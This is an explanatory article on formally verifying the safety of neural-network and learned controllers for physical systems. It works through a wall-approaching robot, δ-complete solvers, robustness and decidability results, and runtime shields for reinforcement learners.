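# Formal verification of continuous and real-valued safety properties for AI controllers

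## What it means to prove an AI controller safe

An AI controller is a program, often a small neural network, that reads sensors and sets the actuators of a physical machine. Engineers use such controllers in autonomous vehicles, robot arms and power systems, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, add cooling towers at the physics laboratory CERN and advisory systems for pilots. Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking the steps, that a system meets a stated requirement. For a controller, the requirement normally concerns the machine rather than the program, such as that a car must stay on the road or a drug level must stay below a toxic limit. Unlike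 testing, which covers only the situations somebody tried, a proof covers every situation its assumptions allow, but none outside them.

### The closed loop

The plant is the physical system under control. Its state is a list of numbers, such as position and speed, that, together with the control input, determine what the plant does next. A differential equation x' = f(x, u) gives the rate at which the state x changes under the control input u.

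At regular intervals, the controller reads the state through the sensors and computes a new u, which stays constant until the next reading while the plant keeps moving. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) and most of control engineering call this zero-order hold. The controller and plant acting on each other over time form the closed loop. Each output of the network changes the state, and the changed state becomes the network's next input, so a small error can compound.

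*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), a yearly comparison of verification tools, includes a typical problem in which a neural network controls a car's cruising speed. The network has five layers of 20 neurons each. Every 0.1 s it computes an acceleration command from the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed. The car ahead suddenly brakes, and for the next 5 s the distance between the cars must stay above a limit that grows with the controlled car's speed. The car ahead may start anywhere between positions 90 and 110, so a proof must cover infinitely many trajectories.

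### Safety properties, invariants and horizons

Informally, a safety property says that some "bad thing" never happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives a formal definition for programs, treating each execution as an infinite sequence of states. A property is a safety property if every execution that violates it reaches a point, after finitely many steps, from which no continuation can satisfy the property. "The robot never passes through the wall" is a safety property. "The robot eventually reaches its charger" is a liveness property instead, because a robot that has not arrived yet may still arrive. The distinction matters in practice because a robot can satisfy the safety property by never moving.

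For a physical system, the bad thing that must never happen is entry into a set of bad states. Proofs that it never happens rest on an invariance argument, as Alpern and Schneider observed for programs. An invariant is a set of states that the system cannot leave once it enters. If the invariant contains every permitted starting state and no bad state, the system is safe however long it runs. Finding such an invariant takes thought because the set of all states that are not bad is often not an invariant. For example, a car travelling at motorway speed towards a wall one metre away has not yet crashed, but it cannot stop in time.

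The horizon is the length of time that a guarantee covers. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines its verification problem over T steps of length δ, so the guarantee ends at time T·δ. The cruise-control requirement has a horizon of 5 s, or 50 control periods. Some uses need a longer horizon. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) verify a network that doses the antibiotic vancomycin every 12 hours, and they want the drug level to stay below the toxic limit for any number of doses. A guarantee with an unlimited horizon needs an invariant or something equivalent, because step-by-step analysis can cover only a finite number of steps.

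### A robot that must not hit a wall

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) uses an example small enough to prove by hand. A robot at distance d from a wall drives straight towards it at speed v, so d' = -v. The top speed V is 25 cm/s, and the controller runs at least once every ε = 0.22 s. Safety means d ≥ 0 at every instant.

Under the control rule, the controller may stop at any time and must stop if d < εV. If d ≥ εV, it may choose any speed from 0 to V. Here εV = 0.22 × 25 = 5.5 cm, the furthest the robot can travel before the controller runs again.

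To see that the rule works, suppose the controller wakes at some distance d₀ ≥ 0, and let t be the time since that moment, so that t never exceeds ε. If the controller stops the robot, the distance stays at d₀, which is not negative. If it drives, then d₀ was at least εV and v is at most V, so

d(t) = d₀ - vt ≥ εV - Vε = 0.

In both cases d is non-negative throughout the interval, including at the next wake, so the next interval starts under the same condition as this one. By induction, the robot never passes through the wall, however long it runs. The invariant, d ≥ 0, is this simple only because the model lets the robot stop instantly. A vehicle that needs room to brake needs an invariant that relates distance to speed.

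The proof does not depend on how the controller picks its speed, so a neural network could pick it, provided that the network obeys the rule. The rule is also stricter than necessary. At 4.4 cm, the robot could safely drive at 20 cm/s for one more interval, but the rule makes it stop.

The proof depends on a model in which the wall stays put, the robot stops at once, the distance reading is exact and the controller never wakes late. The real robot in the experiments needed about 2.5 cm to stop from top speed, and its distance sensor could be off by 3 cm. A reading of 5.5 cm could therefore mean a true distance of 2.5 cm, and at full speed the robot would reach the wall in 0.1 s. Bohrer and colleagues built the stopping distance into the sensed distance and kept a margin of about 3 cm. A margin is the distance by which a bound holds, and it can absorb errors. For example, raising the driving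 threshold from 5.5 to 8.5 cm makes the hand proof valid again for a sensor that is off by up to 3 cm.

### Proof, program, checker and monitor

Someone who reports a "verified controller" may have any of four quite different things in hand.

One is a proof about a model, like the argument just given. Bohrer and colleagues prove the same result in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine programs with differential equations. Their theorem has the form φ → [(ctrl; plant)*]ψ, which means that from any start that satisfies φ, every run of the control-and-motion loop ends in a state that satisfies ψ. Because the motion may end at any moment up to ε, the theorem covers every instant, not only the moments when the controller runs. The proof is about equations, so it applies to a real robot only as far as the robot behaves as they describe.

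Extracting a program from a proof produces a new controller and establishes nothing about a neural network that has already been trained. In constructive mathematics, a proof that something exists must include a method for computing it, and software can turn that method into a program. *Computer-assisted proofs for Lyapunov stability via Sums of Squares certificates* (2020) uses Minlog, a proof system designed for this. For the robot, one could prove that for every d ≥ 0 there is a speed between 0 and V that is safe for the next ε seconds. The shortest proof uses speed 0 every time, so the extracted controller never moves the robot. A proof that distinguishes d ≥ εV from d < εV yields a more useful program, but it relies on comparing real numbers exactly, which no program can do in general.

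A certificate is extra data that an untrusted program supplies with its answer so that a checker can confirm the answer. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured red and blue so that every link joins different colours. The certificate for "yes" is the colouring, and the certificate for "no" is a closed loop with an odd number of links, which cannot be coloured this way. Checking either certificate is much easier than finding it, and proving a short checker correct is feasible where proving the whole search program correct is not. Even short checkers need this proof. The paper reports that a published checker for a related problem lacked one of its necessary tests.

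Certificates for AI controllers take several forms. If a neural network violates a bound, an input that breaks the bound is a sufficient certificate. If the bound holds, the certificate can be a tree, as described in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025). The tree repeats the tool's division into cases, and each branch ends in a list of numbers that a checker can use to confirm that no violation is possible there. For a whole dynamical system, *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) uses a function of the state as the certificate. For the robot, this function is d - v(ε - t). It is non-negative whenever the controller has just followed its rule, its rate of change is -v + v = 0, and d is non-negative as long as the function is. A checker can confirm these facts by algebra without solving the differential equation.

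A runtime monitor runs beside the controller and checks one action at a time. Given the current distance and a proposed speed, it either allows the speed or replaces it with 0. It can guard an unverified network, but a speed that passes at 30 cm is no evidence of what the network will output at 6 cm.

### Soundness, completeness and the trusted base

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls a verification algorithm sound if every property that it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. For controllers, a sound method never reports an unsafe system as safe, and a complete method eventually answers every question in its stated class. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that always answers "unknown" is sound. A tool that accepts a robot controller only if it stops the robot at distances below 5.5 cm is also sound, but it is incomplete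 because it rejects a controller that safely moves closer. A method that answers "safe" after a thousand simulated runs without a crash is not sound. Simulated crashes also need care, so in the comparison by Sasaki and colleagues, the tool CORA confirms a violating run with a rigorous method before reporting it.

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but is not itself proved. *Pre-QED* (2026) lists three parts of it for a project that verifies software libraries: the statement of the theorem, the model of the environment, and the proof checker with the platform it runs on. These apply equally well to controllers. Bohrer and colleagues are unusually explicit about the trusted base of their software, which includes about 12,000 lines of theorem-prover code, a hand-written parser, the procedure that settles arithmetic questions, and the assumption that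 the untrusted controller cannot write into the monitor's memory.

The theorem's statement is the part most easily overlooked. *SoK* (2026) points out that a misstated theorem can pass the proof checker and still establish nothing. The vancomycin study shows how easily this could happen. The first formula that Sirman and colleagues write down requires only that some list of doses keeps the drug level under the limit, and a list of zeros satisfies it. They then move on to a theorem about the doses the controller itself chooses, which is the one that matters to a patient.

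### Finite claims and real-valued claims

A program can check the claim "the controller never outputs *accelerate* in these 44 states" by running the controller once in each state. Such a property is finitary, meaning that finitely many exact checks on finite data settle whether it holds. If the property is false, at least one of the checks fails.

The property "d stays non-negative at every instant" is different because it is real-valued. It covers a continuum of starting distances, speeds and times, so no list of tests can check every case. Abate notes that model checking, the standard technique for exploring all the states of a program, mostly deals with finite or countable sets of states, while physical systems have uncountably many. The hand proof avoided this problem by using an inequality that holds for all values at once.

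Checking only when the controller wakes is enough for the robot, because its distance never increases between wakes and is therefore smallest at the end of each interval. For vancomycin, checking only at dosing times can miss a toxic peak between doses. In the model of Sirman and colleagues, the concentration from a dose rises and then falls, peaking at time ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ - kₑ), where kₐ and kₑ are the patient's rates of absorption and elimination. Calculating the peak also involves logarithms and exponentials, whose values a computer can usually only approximate.

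Digital sensors deliver finitely many readings, so in principle any claim about the controller alone covers finitely many cases. But the cruise controller's five inputs, at 32 bits each, allow 2¹⁶⁰ combinations (about 10⁴⁸), too many to check one by one, and the car's motion between readings is still continuous.

### Why a neural network resists reasoning by hand

A neural network is a sequence of precise instructions like any other program, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) concludes that it can in principle be formally verified. The difficulty is that its instructions don't show why the controller is safe. In a hand-written robot controller, a line such as "if d < 5.5, set v to 0" is both the instruction and the reason the robot is safe. A network has only multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions, with weights set by training. Daggitt and colleagues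 write that the network, unlike the plant and the conventional software, has no semantically meaningful parts into which a person could divide it.

This gets worse as networks grow. One aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark in the comparison by Sasaki and colleagues uses nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 units. Each unit is either on, passing along its positive input, or off, outputting zero. The 100 units in a network therefore have up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) on/off patterns, each with its own linear formula from input to output. Sasaki and colleagues also cite the result that verifying such networks is NP-complete, so no known method has a running time that stays polynomial in the size of the network.

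For the robot, speed v is safe for one interval exactly when vε ≤ d. A network N that maps distance to speed is therefore safe if 0 ≤ N(d) ≤ V and N(d) ≤ d/ε for every d ≥ 0. At 2.2 cm, for instance, the output must not exceed 10 cm/s. This condition constrains only the network, so checking it doesn't require modeling the plant or the passage of time. But it must hold at infinitely many distances, and it can't be checked by inspecting any single weight.

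## Deciding which safety questions a program can answer

A project that turns a safety proof into a program should first classify the property as finitary or real-valued. A program can decide any finitary property by running its checks, given enough time and memory. For a real-valued property, the program may have only approximations, and then it cannot decide some comparisons, such as the robot's test d ≥ 5.5 cm, however long it runs.

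### Real numbers as procedures

A program cannot store every digit of an arbitrary real number, but it can store a procedure that produces approximations on request. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *Delta-Decidability over the Reals*, define a "name" of a real number as a function that takes a whole number i and returns a rational number less than 2⁻ⁱ away from it. For √2, a request with i = 10 might return 1.414. Brough (2026), in *Formalizing the Real Numbers in Homotopy Type Theory with Cubical Agda*, uses the same idea with an error tolerance in place of i. Many quantities in a safety proof come in this form, such as the peak drug level in the vancomycin model or a car's position computed by a differential equation solver.

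No program can decide x ≥ 0 for every number given in this way. Suppose a program P always stops with the right answer. If P is run on the procedure that returns 0 for every request, which describes x = 0, it outputs "yes" after finitely many requests. Let n be the largest i that it requested, and let y = -2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾. A valid procedure for y may return 0 for every request up to n, because 0 is close enough to y, and return y itself for every later one. P receives the same values as before and outputs "yes" again, although y is negative.

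P still cannot decide whether x ≥ 0 if it can read the procedure's code. For any program M, the procedure can respond to request i by running M for i steps and returning -2⁻ᵏ if M halted at step k, or 0 if M has not halted. Then x is 0 if M never halts and negative if it does, so deciding x ≥ 0 would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable. Gao and colleagues use numbers of this kind in their undecidability proof. The difficulty is older than Turing's work. According to *Computability and analysis* (2012), Émile Borel, around 1912, described the equality of two computable numbers as the first problem of the theory.

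The limit doesn't apply to numbers stored in full. If a sensor delivers the decimal 5.5, a program can compare it exactly with 5.5. But the safety claim is about the actual distance, which the decimal only approximates.

### Why every such test fails

A program that computes a real function f must produce each approximation of f(x) after reading only finitely many approximations of x. The same approximations could fit any number close enough to x, so f must have nearly the same value there. Computable functions on the reals are therefore continuous.

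A yes/no question is a function with only two values. Neumann (2025), in *Deciding Robust Instances of an Escape Problem for Dynamical Systems*, points out that a continuous function from a connected space, such as the real line, to two separate points must be constant. A program can therefore decide a yes/no question for every real number only if the answer is always the same.

The same restriction applies to control laws. *On the Complexity of Real Functions* explains that a function defined by one formula on each side of a join is computable only if the two formulas agree at the join. The law "25 cm/s from 5.5 cm upwards, 0 below" jumps at 5.5 cm, so no program computes it for every distance. The law v = min(25, d/0.22) has no jump and is computable. It is safe because the robot never travels further than d in one interval, but it has no margin for error, so a computed speed 0.1 cm/s too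 high could carry the robot 0.022 cm past the wall.

### Testing with two thresholds

A program can confirm x > 0 whenever it is true. It requests approximations for i = 1, 2, 3, … and stops once an approximation q is at least 2⁻ⁱ, because then x > q - 2⁻ⁱ ≥ 0. If x is positive, the program stops by the time 2⁻ⁱ falls to x/2. If x is zero or negative, it never stops. A program can therefore confirm that the robot is short of the wall or past it, but it can't confirm d ≥ 0 when the robot is exactly at the wall.

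Given two thresholds a < b, a program can always establish either x > a or x < b. It requests one approximation q of x with an error below (b - a)/2 and compares q with the midpoint of a and b. This comparison is exact when a and b are rational. If q is at or above the midpoint, then x > a; otherwise, x < b.

When x lies between a and b, both statements are true and the program may report either, so two procedures for the same x can lead to different reports. The continuity argument does not apply to this test because the result is not a function of x alone. *The physical Church-Turing thesis and non deterministic computation over the real numbers* (2023) calls computation that depends on how a number is presented "non extensional".

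In the robot example, a = 5.5 cm and b = 6.0 cm. The program computes the distance to within 0.25 cm and compares the approximation with 5.75 cm. If the approximation is at least 5.75 cm, the true distance exceeds 5.5 cm and the robot may drive. If it is below 5.75 cm, the true distance is less than 6.0 cm and the robot brakes. At a true distance of 5.6 cm, the robot may drive if the approximation is 5.8 cm but brakes if it is 5.7 cm. Both actions are safe because, by the hand proof, the robot can stop safely at any distance. However, the robot may stop up to 0.5 cm earlier than the exact rule requires.

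The method needs an overlap in which both actions are safe. Suppose a car approaching an amber light can stop in time only from 40 m or more, and can clear the junction only from 40 m or less. A controller must then stop the car at every distance above 40 m and drive on at every distance below it, which no program can do from approximations of the distance. A longer amber phase would fix this. If it let the car clear the junction from 45 m, for example, both actions would be safe between 40 m and 45 m.

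A real sensor's precision cannot be increased on demand, so its error limits how narrow the gap can be. The robot's sensor may be off by 3 cm either way, so the gap must be 6 cm wide, with thresholds at 5.5 and 11.5 cm. The reading is compared with the midpoint, 8.5 cm, which is also the driving threshold that the hand proof needed for this sensor. Neumann considers the objection that computable analysis unrealistically assumes unlimited precision, and replies that a program that computes a function at single points can be converted automatically into one that bounds the function over a whole region of inputs. A runtime monitor can use such bounds to test intervals instead of single values.

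### Decidable and undecidable classes

Some questions about real numbers have exact inputs rather than approximations. The robot's safety condition for one interval is a finite formula: for all d ≥ 5.5, all v from 0 to 25 and all t from 0 to 0.22, d - vt ≥ 0. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every such formula built from rational constants, addition, multiplication, comparisons, logical connectives and "for all" or "there exists" over the reals. The algorithm eliminates the quantifiers. For instance, for v ≥ 0, "there is a t from 0 to 0.22 with d - vt < 0" is equivalent to d < 0.22v, which no longer contains t. The method works without any margin, so it confirms the robot's formula even though the distance can fall to exactly 0.

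Gao and colleagues cite a doubly exponential lower bound on the complexity of general quantifier elimination, even for linear formulas. Polynomials also cannot express many of the functions control engineers need, such as the sine of a vehicle's heading.

Formulas over the real numbers become undecidable when sine is allowed alongside addition and multiplication, a result related to Richardson's theorem on elementary functions. This happens because sine can be used to define the whole numbers. If p lies between 3 and 4 and sin(p) = 0, then p is π, and sin(py) = 0 holds exactly when y is a whole number. A program that decided all such formulas could tell whether any polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, which no program can do. The argument uses unbounded variables, but a controller's variables are bounded. In 2012, Gao and colleagues listed the bounded case as an open question,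 but thought it plausible that it was undecidable too.

Motion over time adds another source of undecidability. A hybrid system combines a finite set of modes with variables that change continuously in each mode. Ratschan (2017), in *Foundations of the Automatic Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives the example of a thermostat. The temperature x follows x' = 30 - x with the heating on until it reaches 21 degrees, then x' = -x with the heating off until it falls to 19. The reachability problem is to determine whether some run of the system enters a given set of states. A safety question is a reachability question in which those states are the unsafe ones.

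*What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) studies systems in which each variable's rate of change stays within a fixed interval in each mode. In its example, the water level in a tank falls at 2 to 4 cm/s or rises at 1 to 3 cm/s, depending on a valve. Reachability, the question of whether a system can enter a given set of states, is decidable if the system never compares variables with different rate limits and gives each variable a new value whenever its limits change. Dropping either restriction makes reachability undecidable, even for a system of ordinary clocks plus one stopwatch, which can pause and resume. The proof makes such a system simulate a two-counter machine, which can carry out any computation, so deciding reachability would solve the halting problem.

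The robot belongs to an undecidable class of this kind. Its distance changes while it drives and stays constant while it is stopped, and nothing resets the distance in between. Undecidability means that no single program can settle every system in the class, but a particular system may still be easy, and the hand proof of this robot's safety takes only a few lines. For numerical methods, Platzer and Clarke (2007) showed that even one step of computing which states a continuous flow reaches is not semidecidable, meaning that no procedure can be relied on to confirm even the positive answers.

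### Decisions up to δ

Gao and colleagues recovered decidability by changing what counts as a correct answer. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *Delta-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, then proposed the change as a standard for solvers. The user supplies a formula stating that some values within given bounds satisfy certain constraints, together with a positive rational number δ. A δ-complete solver returns one of two answers:

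- "unsat": no values satisfy the formula;
- "δ-sat": some values satisfy a weakened formula in which every constraint may be off by δ, so that f = 0 becomes |f| ≤ δ.

Both answers can be correct at once, and the solver may then return either. This is the two-threshold test applied to a whole formula. Such a solver exists because the functions are computable and the variables are bounded, so a program can find a grid fine enough that each function changes by less than δ/4 between any point and its nearest grid point. The program evaluates each function at every grid point to within δ/8 and compares the absolute value of the result with δ/2. For a single equation f = 0, if the absolute value is below δ/2 at some grid point, then |f| is below 5δ/8 there, and "δ-sat" is correct. Otherwise, |f| is at least 3δ/8 on the grid and at least δ/8 everywhere, so "unsat" is correct. Practical solvers such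 as dReal divide the region into boxes and discard those that cannot contain a solution.

To check safety, the formula should describe a failure. If it states that the system can enter a bad state within n steps, "unsat" is an exact proof that the system is safe for those n steps. The answer "δ-sat" means that the system either is unsafe or would become unsafe if the constraints changed by up to δ, so it does not prove that the real system fails. Gao and colleagues argue that this answer still matters, because a system that such a small change would make unsafe can hardly count as safe in practice. The same approach tests a proposed invariant by checking its negation, and "unsat" proves that the invariant holds. If the answer is "δ-sat", the invariant may or may not hold, and the user can try a smaller δ.

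Suppose that the robot drives from at least 5.5 cm and the formula requires d - vt < 0. No values satisfy it, but the distance can reach exactly 0, so the weakened formula is satisfiable and a solver may return "δ-sat" however small δ is. If the robot drives only from at least 6.0 cm, the distance never falls below 0.5 cm, and the solver must return "unsat" for any δ below 0.5.

δ applies to the formula as written, so with lengths in metres, δ = 0.1 means 10 cm. Gao and colleagues describe a version of their method that answers either "false" or "δ-true". If this version were asked about the claim d ≥ 0 itself, rather than its negation, "δ-true" would establish only d ≥ -δ, which allows the robot to be up to δ past the wall.

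The relaxation also keeps the problem's complexity manageable in theory. For formulas of this kind with exponentials and sine, the δ-decision problem is NP-complete, as is verifying the collision-avoidance networks. With differential equations it is PSPACE-complete, so the memory needed grows only polynomially. Gao and colleagues also showed that if a formula may contain arbitrary computable functions, the problem is undecidable unless it has both bounds and a margin.

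### Robust safety

A user of a δ-complete solver has to choose δ in advance. Ratschan's *Safety verification of non-linear hybrid systems is quasi-decidable* gives an algorithm that needs no such choice. The algorithm may run forever, but it always halts if the problem is robust, meaning that small changes to the system do not change whether it is safe. Ratschan calls a problem with such an algorithm quasi-decidable.

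*PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (Blanc, 2026) defines disturbance for systems that move in steps. At each step, if the undisturbed system would move from x to f(x), the ε-perturbed system may move to any point less than ε away from f(x). A system is robust if every point that is reachable for every ε > 0 is also reachable without disturbance. Reachability is decidable for robust systems because a program can search for a path to the target while also searching for an ε at which the target is unreachable.

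The second search looks for a witness for unreachability. *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems* (2023) describes this witness as a set that contains the start, excludes the target and cannot be left even under disturbances of size ε. The set is an invariant with a margin, and the size of the margin affects how much memory the problem needs. Blanc reports that for suitably well-behaved systems, the problem needs only polynomial memory if the allowed disturbance is 2⁻ᵖ, where p grows polynomially with the size of the input.

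Neumann gives a simple procedure for deciding whether a run from a given starting point ever leaves a given set. It encloses the first few points of the run in boxes. If a box lies entirely outside the set, the run leaves the set. If the boxes lie inside the set and the system maps their union into itself, the run never leaves. Otherwise the procedure tries again with smaller boxes and more steps. It halts on every robust case, and no correct procedure halts on any other case.

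The hand-proved robot is not robustly safe in this sense. Once stopped 1 cm from the wall, it stays there only because the model has d' = 0 exactly. Any constant drift toward the wall would eventually cause a collision, and at 0.001 cm/s this would take less than 17 minutes. A controller that reversed whenever the robot came too close could correct the drift. Alternatively, the designer could show that the brakes hold and allow only disturbances that scale with the commanded speed, since robustness depends on which disturbances the definition allows.

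Logic provides another way to exclude borderline cases. *Differential Equations as Fixpoints and Games* (2025) gives an example. If x starts at 0 or above and rises at rate 1 for up to one second, it can always reach x ≥ 1 but not always x > 1, so the first claim is true but not robust. Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026), in *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, exclude such claims by requiring strict inequalities in what is to be proved and weak ones in assumptions. The formula x > 0, for example, is then robustly true at x = 1, robustly false at x = -1 and undetermined at x = 0, and these are the only three statuses a formula can have. They prove that every true claim of the permitted form has a proof, even with no time limit. The theorem covers only claims that a system *can* reach a state, so it guarantees that a robustly unsafe system can be proved unsafe, but not that a safe system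 can be proved safe.

### Does every physical system have a margin?

One could argue that these limits are harmless because no physical system sits exactly on a boundary. Fränzle's *Analysis of hybrid systems* (1999) made this argument early and gave a method that can fail only where safety depends on the complete absence of noise. Ratschan likewise argues that engineers usually design systems to be robust, so a procedure that halts on all robust systems covers the cases that matter in practice.

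The argument is reasonable for a well-designed machine, but a proof is about a stated claim, which may have no margin even if the machine does. The robot's threshold of 5.5 cm is exactly the distance it can travel in one interval. Tuning a threshold for performance tends to remove this margin, because every centimetre of it makes the robot stop earlier.

Allowing for imprecise measurement is not enough to restore decidability either. In *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems*, Henzinger and Raskin (2000) studied "fuzzy" systems that accept bundles of runs with slightly different event times instead of single runs. Reachability remained undecidable for systems with interval-bounded rates, because a bundle of positive width can still encode a computation. This is compatible with Ratschan's result, which requires the answer to survive changes to the system itself, because Henzinger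 and Raskin vary only the timing of runs and keep the system's rules exact. They also distinguish requiring that some ε exists from using a fixed ε, and a fixed ε is known to give decidability in many cases. Random noise alone does not remove the problem. *Decisiveness of Stochastic Systems and its Application to Hybrid Models* (2020) proves reachability undecidable even for a class of hybrid systems whose time delays are random and continuously distributed.

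A margin may also exist without anyone knowing its size. If a quasi-decision procedure has run for a week, the user cannot tell whether it will ever finish, and no general program can determine this in advance. Gao and colleagues proved that if truth is undecidable for a class of bounded formulas, then so is the question of whether a formula in that class is robust for a given δ. A project therefore needs to state a numerical margin in the claim.

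### Restating an exact claim with a margin

The following steps turn an exact claim into one that a program can settle from approximations. The figures are for the robot.

1. **List the data.** Note which quantities the program receives exactly and which only approximately. If all the data are finite and exact, keep the exact claim. If the claim is a small polynomial formula with rational constants, an exact decision procedure may also be enough. The robot's distance is approximate, with an error of up to 3 cm.

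2. **Strengthen the conclusion.** Replace d ≥ 0 with d ≥ 0.5, and require the robot to start at least 0.5 cm from the wall. Keep the assumptions weak, so that they include their boundary cases: the speed is at most 25 cm/s and the interval at most 0.22 s.

3. **Replace equalities with ranges.** A controller cannot confirm x = v for real numbers. Abou El Wafa and Platzer suggest testing whether x lies between v - 0.1 and v + 0.1 instead. For the robot, "the reading r equals d" becomes |r - d| ≤ 3.

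4. **Split each branch.** Choose two thresholds whose gap is at least twice the data error, and check that both actions are safe between them. Driving now requires a true distance of at least 6.0 cm, the 5.5 cm of travel plus the 0.5 cm margin. The thresholds are therefore 6.0 and 12.0 cm, and the robot drives only if r ≥ 9.0.

5. **Bound everything else.** Give every variable a range. Limit the horizon too, unless an invariant covers unlimited time. In this model d ≥ 0.5 is such an invariant, provided that a stopped robot does not drift.

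6. **Choose δ from the margin.** Ask a solver for values with d - vt < 0, and count how many constraints the weakening relaxes. If r ≥ 9.0 is a bound on a variable, it stays fixed. The sensor constraint and the collision constraint each give way by δ, so the 0.5 cm margin must cover 2δ, and any δ below 0.25 forces the answer "unsat". Rounding errors in the running code need their own share of the margin.

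The restated rule makes the robot less useful near the wall. It may now stop with as much as 12 cm to spare, compared with 5.5 cm under the exact rule, and almost all of the difference comes from the sensor's error. Halving that error to 1.5 cm would reduce the 12 cm to 9 cm.

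## Building an exact checker for a finite controller

When every quantity in a safety claim is a whole number from a limited range, the claim needs no margin, and a short algorithm finds the largest invariant that contains no bad state. The algorithm outputs a table that is both the safety proof and the program that enforces it.

### Deleting doomed states

Suppose the robot's distance d from the wall is 0 to 10 cells and its speed v is 0 to 3 cells per step. At each step the controller chooses a new speed w, also from 0 to 3, that differs from v by at most 1. The distance then falls by w, and the robot crashes if the result is negative. There are 11 × 4 = 44 states (d, v), and the robot has not crashed in any of them.

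The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the set of all states that are not bad.
2. Delete every state from which no action leads back into the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass deletes nothing.

From (0,2), even braking gives w = 1 and a distance of -1, so every action causes a crash. From (0,3) and (1,3), w is at least 2, so every action causes a crash there too. The first pass deletes these three states.

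The second pass deletes (2,3), because braking from there leads to (0,2), which is no longer in the set, and staying at speed 3 causes a crash immediately. State (3,3) stays in the set because the robot can brake to (1,2), then to (0,1), and then stop. A third pass deletes nothing, so 40 states remain.

| Speed | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | kept | kept | kept | kept |
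| 1 | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| 2 | pass 1 | kept | kept | kept |
| 3 | pass 1 | pass 1 | pass 2 | kept |

The remaining states are exactly those with d ≥ v(v-1)/2. Under the hardest braking, the robot travels (v-1) + (v-2) + … + 0 = v(v-1)/2 cells before it stops. A person could find this rule by hand, but the algorithm also works for systems with no neat formula. It always finishes, because every pass except the last deletes at least one of finitely many states.

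### Why the table is also a proof and a monitor

Every remaining state has an action that leads back into the set, or the last pass would have deleted it. By induction, a controller that always takes such an action never crashes the robot. From a state deleted in pass k, the robot crashes within k steps whatever the controller does. The algorithm is therefore sound and complete for this model.

For each remaining state, the lookup table lists the actions that lead back into the set. It contains 86 of the 101 state-action pairs for the 40 states. A runtime monitor looks up each proposed action and replaces it with braking if it is not in the table. For this robot, the lookup reduces to one comparison, because the table allows a new speed w exactly when d ≥ w(w+1)/2. For instance, speed 3 needs a distance of at least 6.

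Of the 15 excluded combinations, only 7 cause a crash immediately. The other 8, such as keeping speed 3 at distance 5, lead to a deleted state. A monitor that checked only the next position would allow all 8.

A program can also use the table to verify a trained network that runs without a monitor. It runs the network once in each of the 40 states and checks whether the output is in the table. If every output is, the robot stays safe indefinitely from any of those states. If an output is missing, the network will crash the robot whenever the robot reaches that state.

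A separate checker can confirm that all 86 entries in the table lead back into the set and that every state in the set has at least one entry, so nobody has to trust the program that built the table. The checker can also use the pass numbers to verify the deletions, by confirming that every action from a deleted state leads to a crash or to a state with a lower pass number. Program extraction also aims to combine proof and program, but for a much wider range of theorems.

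### Shields for learned controllers

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and this process does not guarantee safety. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, introduced the deletion algorithm to this field, adapting an earlier method for enforcing requirements on reactive systems. They call the resulting table a shield. It can give the learner a list of safe actions before each choice or correct an unsafe choice afterwards. A shield that corrects choices must stay in place after training, because the learner may never have learned to avoid the unsafe actions.

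Their version also handles an uncertain environment by keeping a state only if some action leads back into the set whatever the environment does. One example is a 100-litre water tank whose valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second when open, while 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. The level must stay below 100 litres, and the valve must hold each setting for at least three seconds. The algorithm analyses 602 states and produces a shield that prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres.

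Alshiekh and colleagues proved that the shield enforces the requirement and interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation, whatever the learner did next. Both results depend on the model, so the guarantee would no longer apply if the real inflow reached 3 litres per second.

Building a shield took at most two seconds in the experiments with reported build times. In a driving simulation, the unshielded learner was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed. The driving shield took little computation to build because its only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall.

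More recent tools extend shields to actions with random outcomes and guarantee a limit on the probability of failure. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model from the training environment, so the user doesn't have to write one, and computes the risk of every combination of state and action. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) measures the overhead of running a shield. The extra memory grows at most linearly with the number of state-action pairs. A shield built while the system runs blocked only slightly more actions than one built in advance, but its updates made it slower to consult.

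A shield can be fast and permissive without being exact. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He et al., 2024) describes Aegis, which replaces the table with a simple linear controller. Aegis uses the linear controller's command whenever the network's command differs from it by more than a threshold. Across eight simulated systems, Aegis added an average of 1.28 s of running time and 0.85 MB of memory, compared with 2.76 s and 3.34 MB for an earlier method. It intervened 313 times per 1,000 runs instead of 473. No runs were unsafe with either shield, compared with 79 in 1,000 without one.

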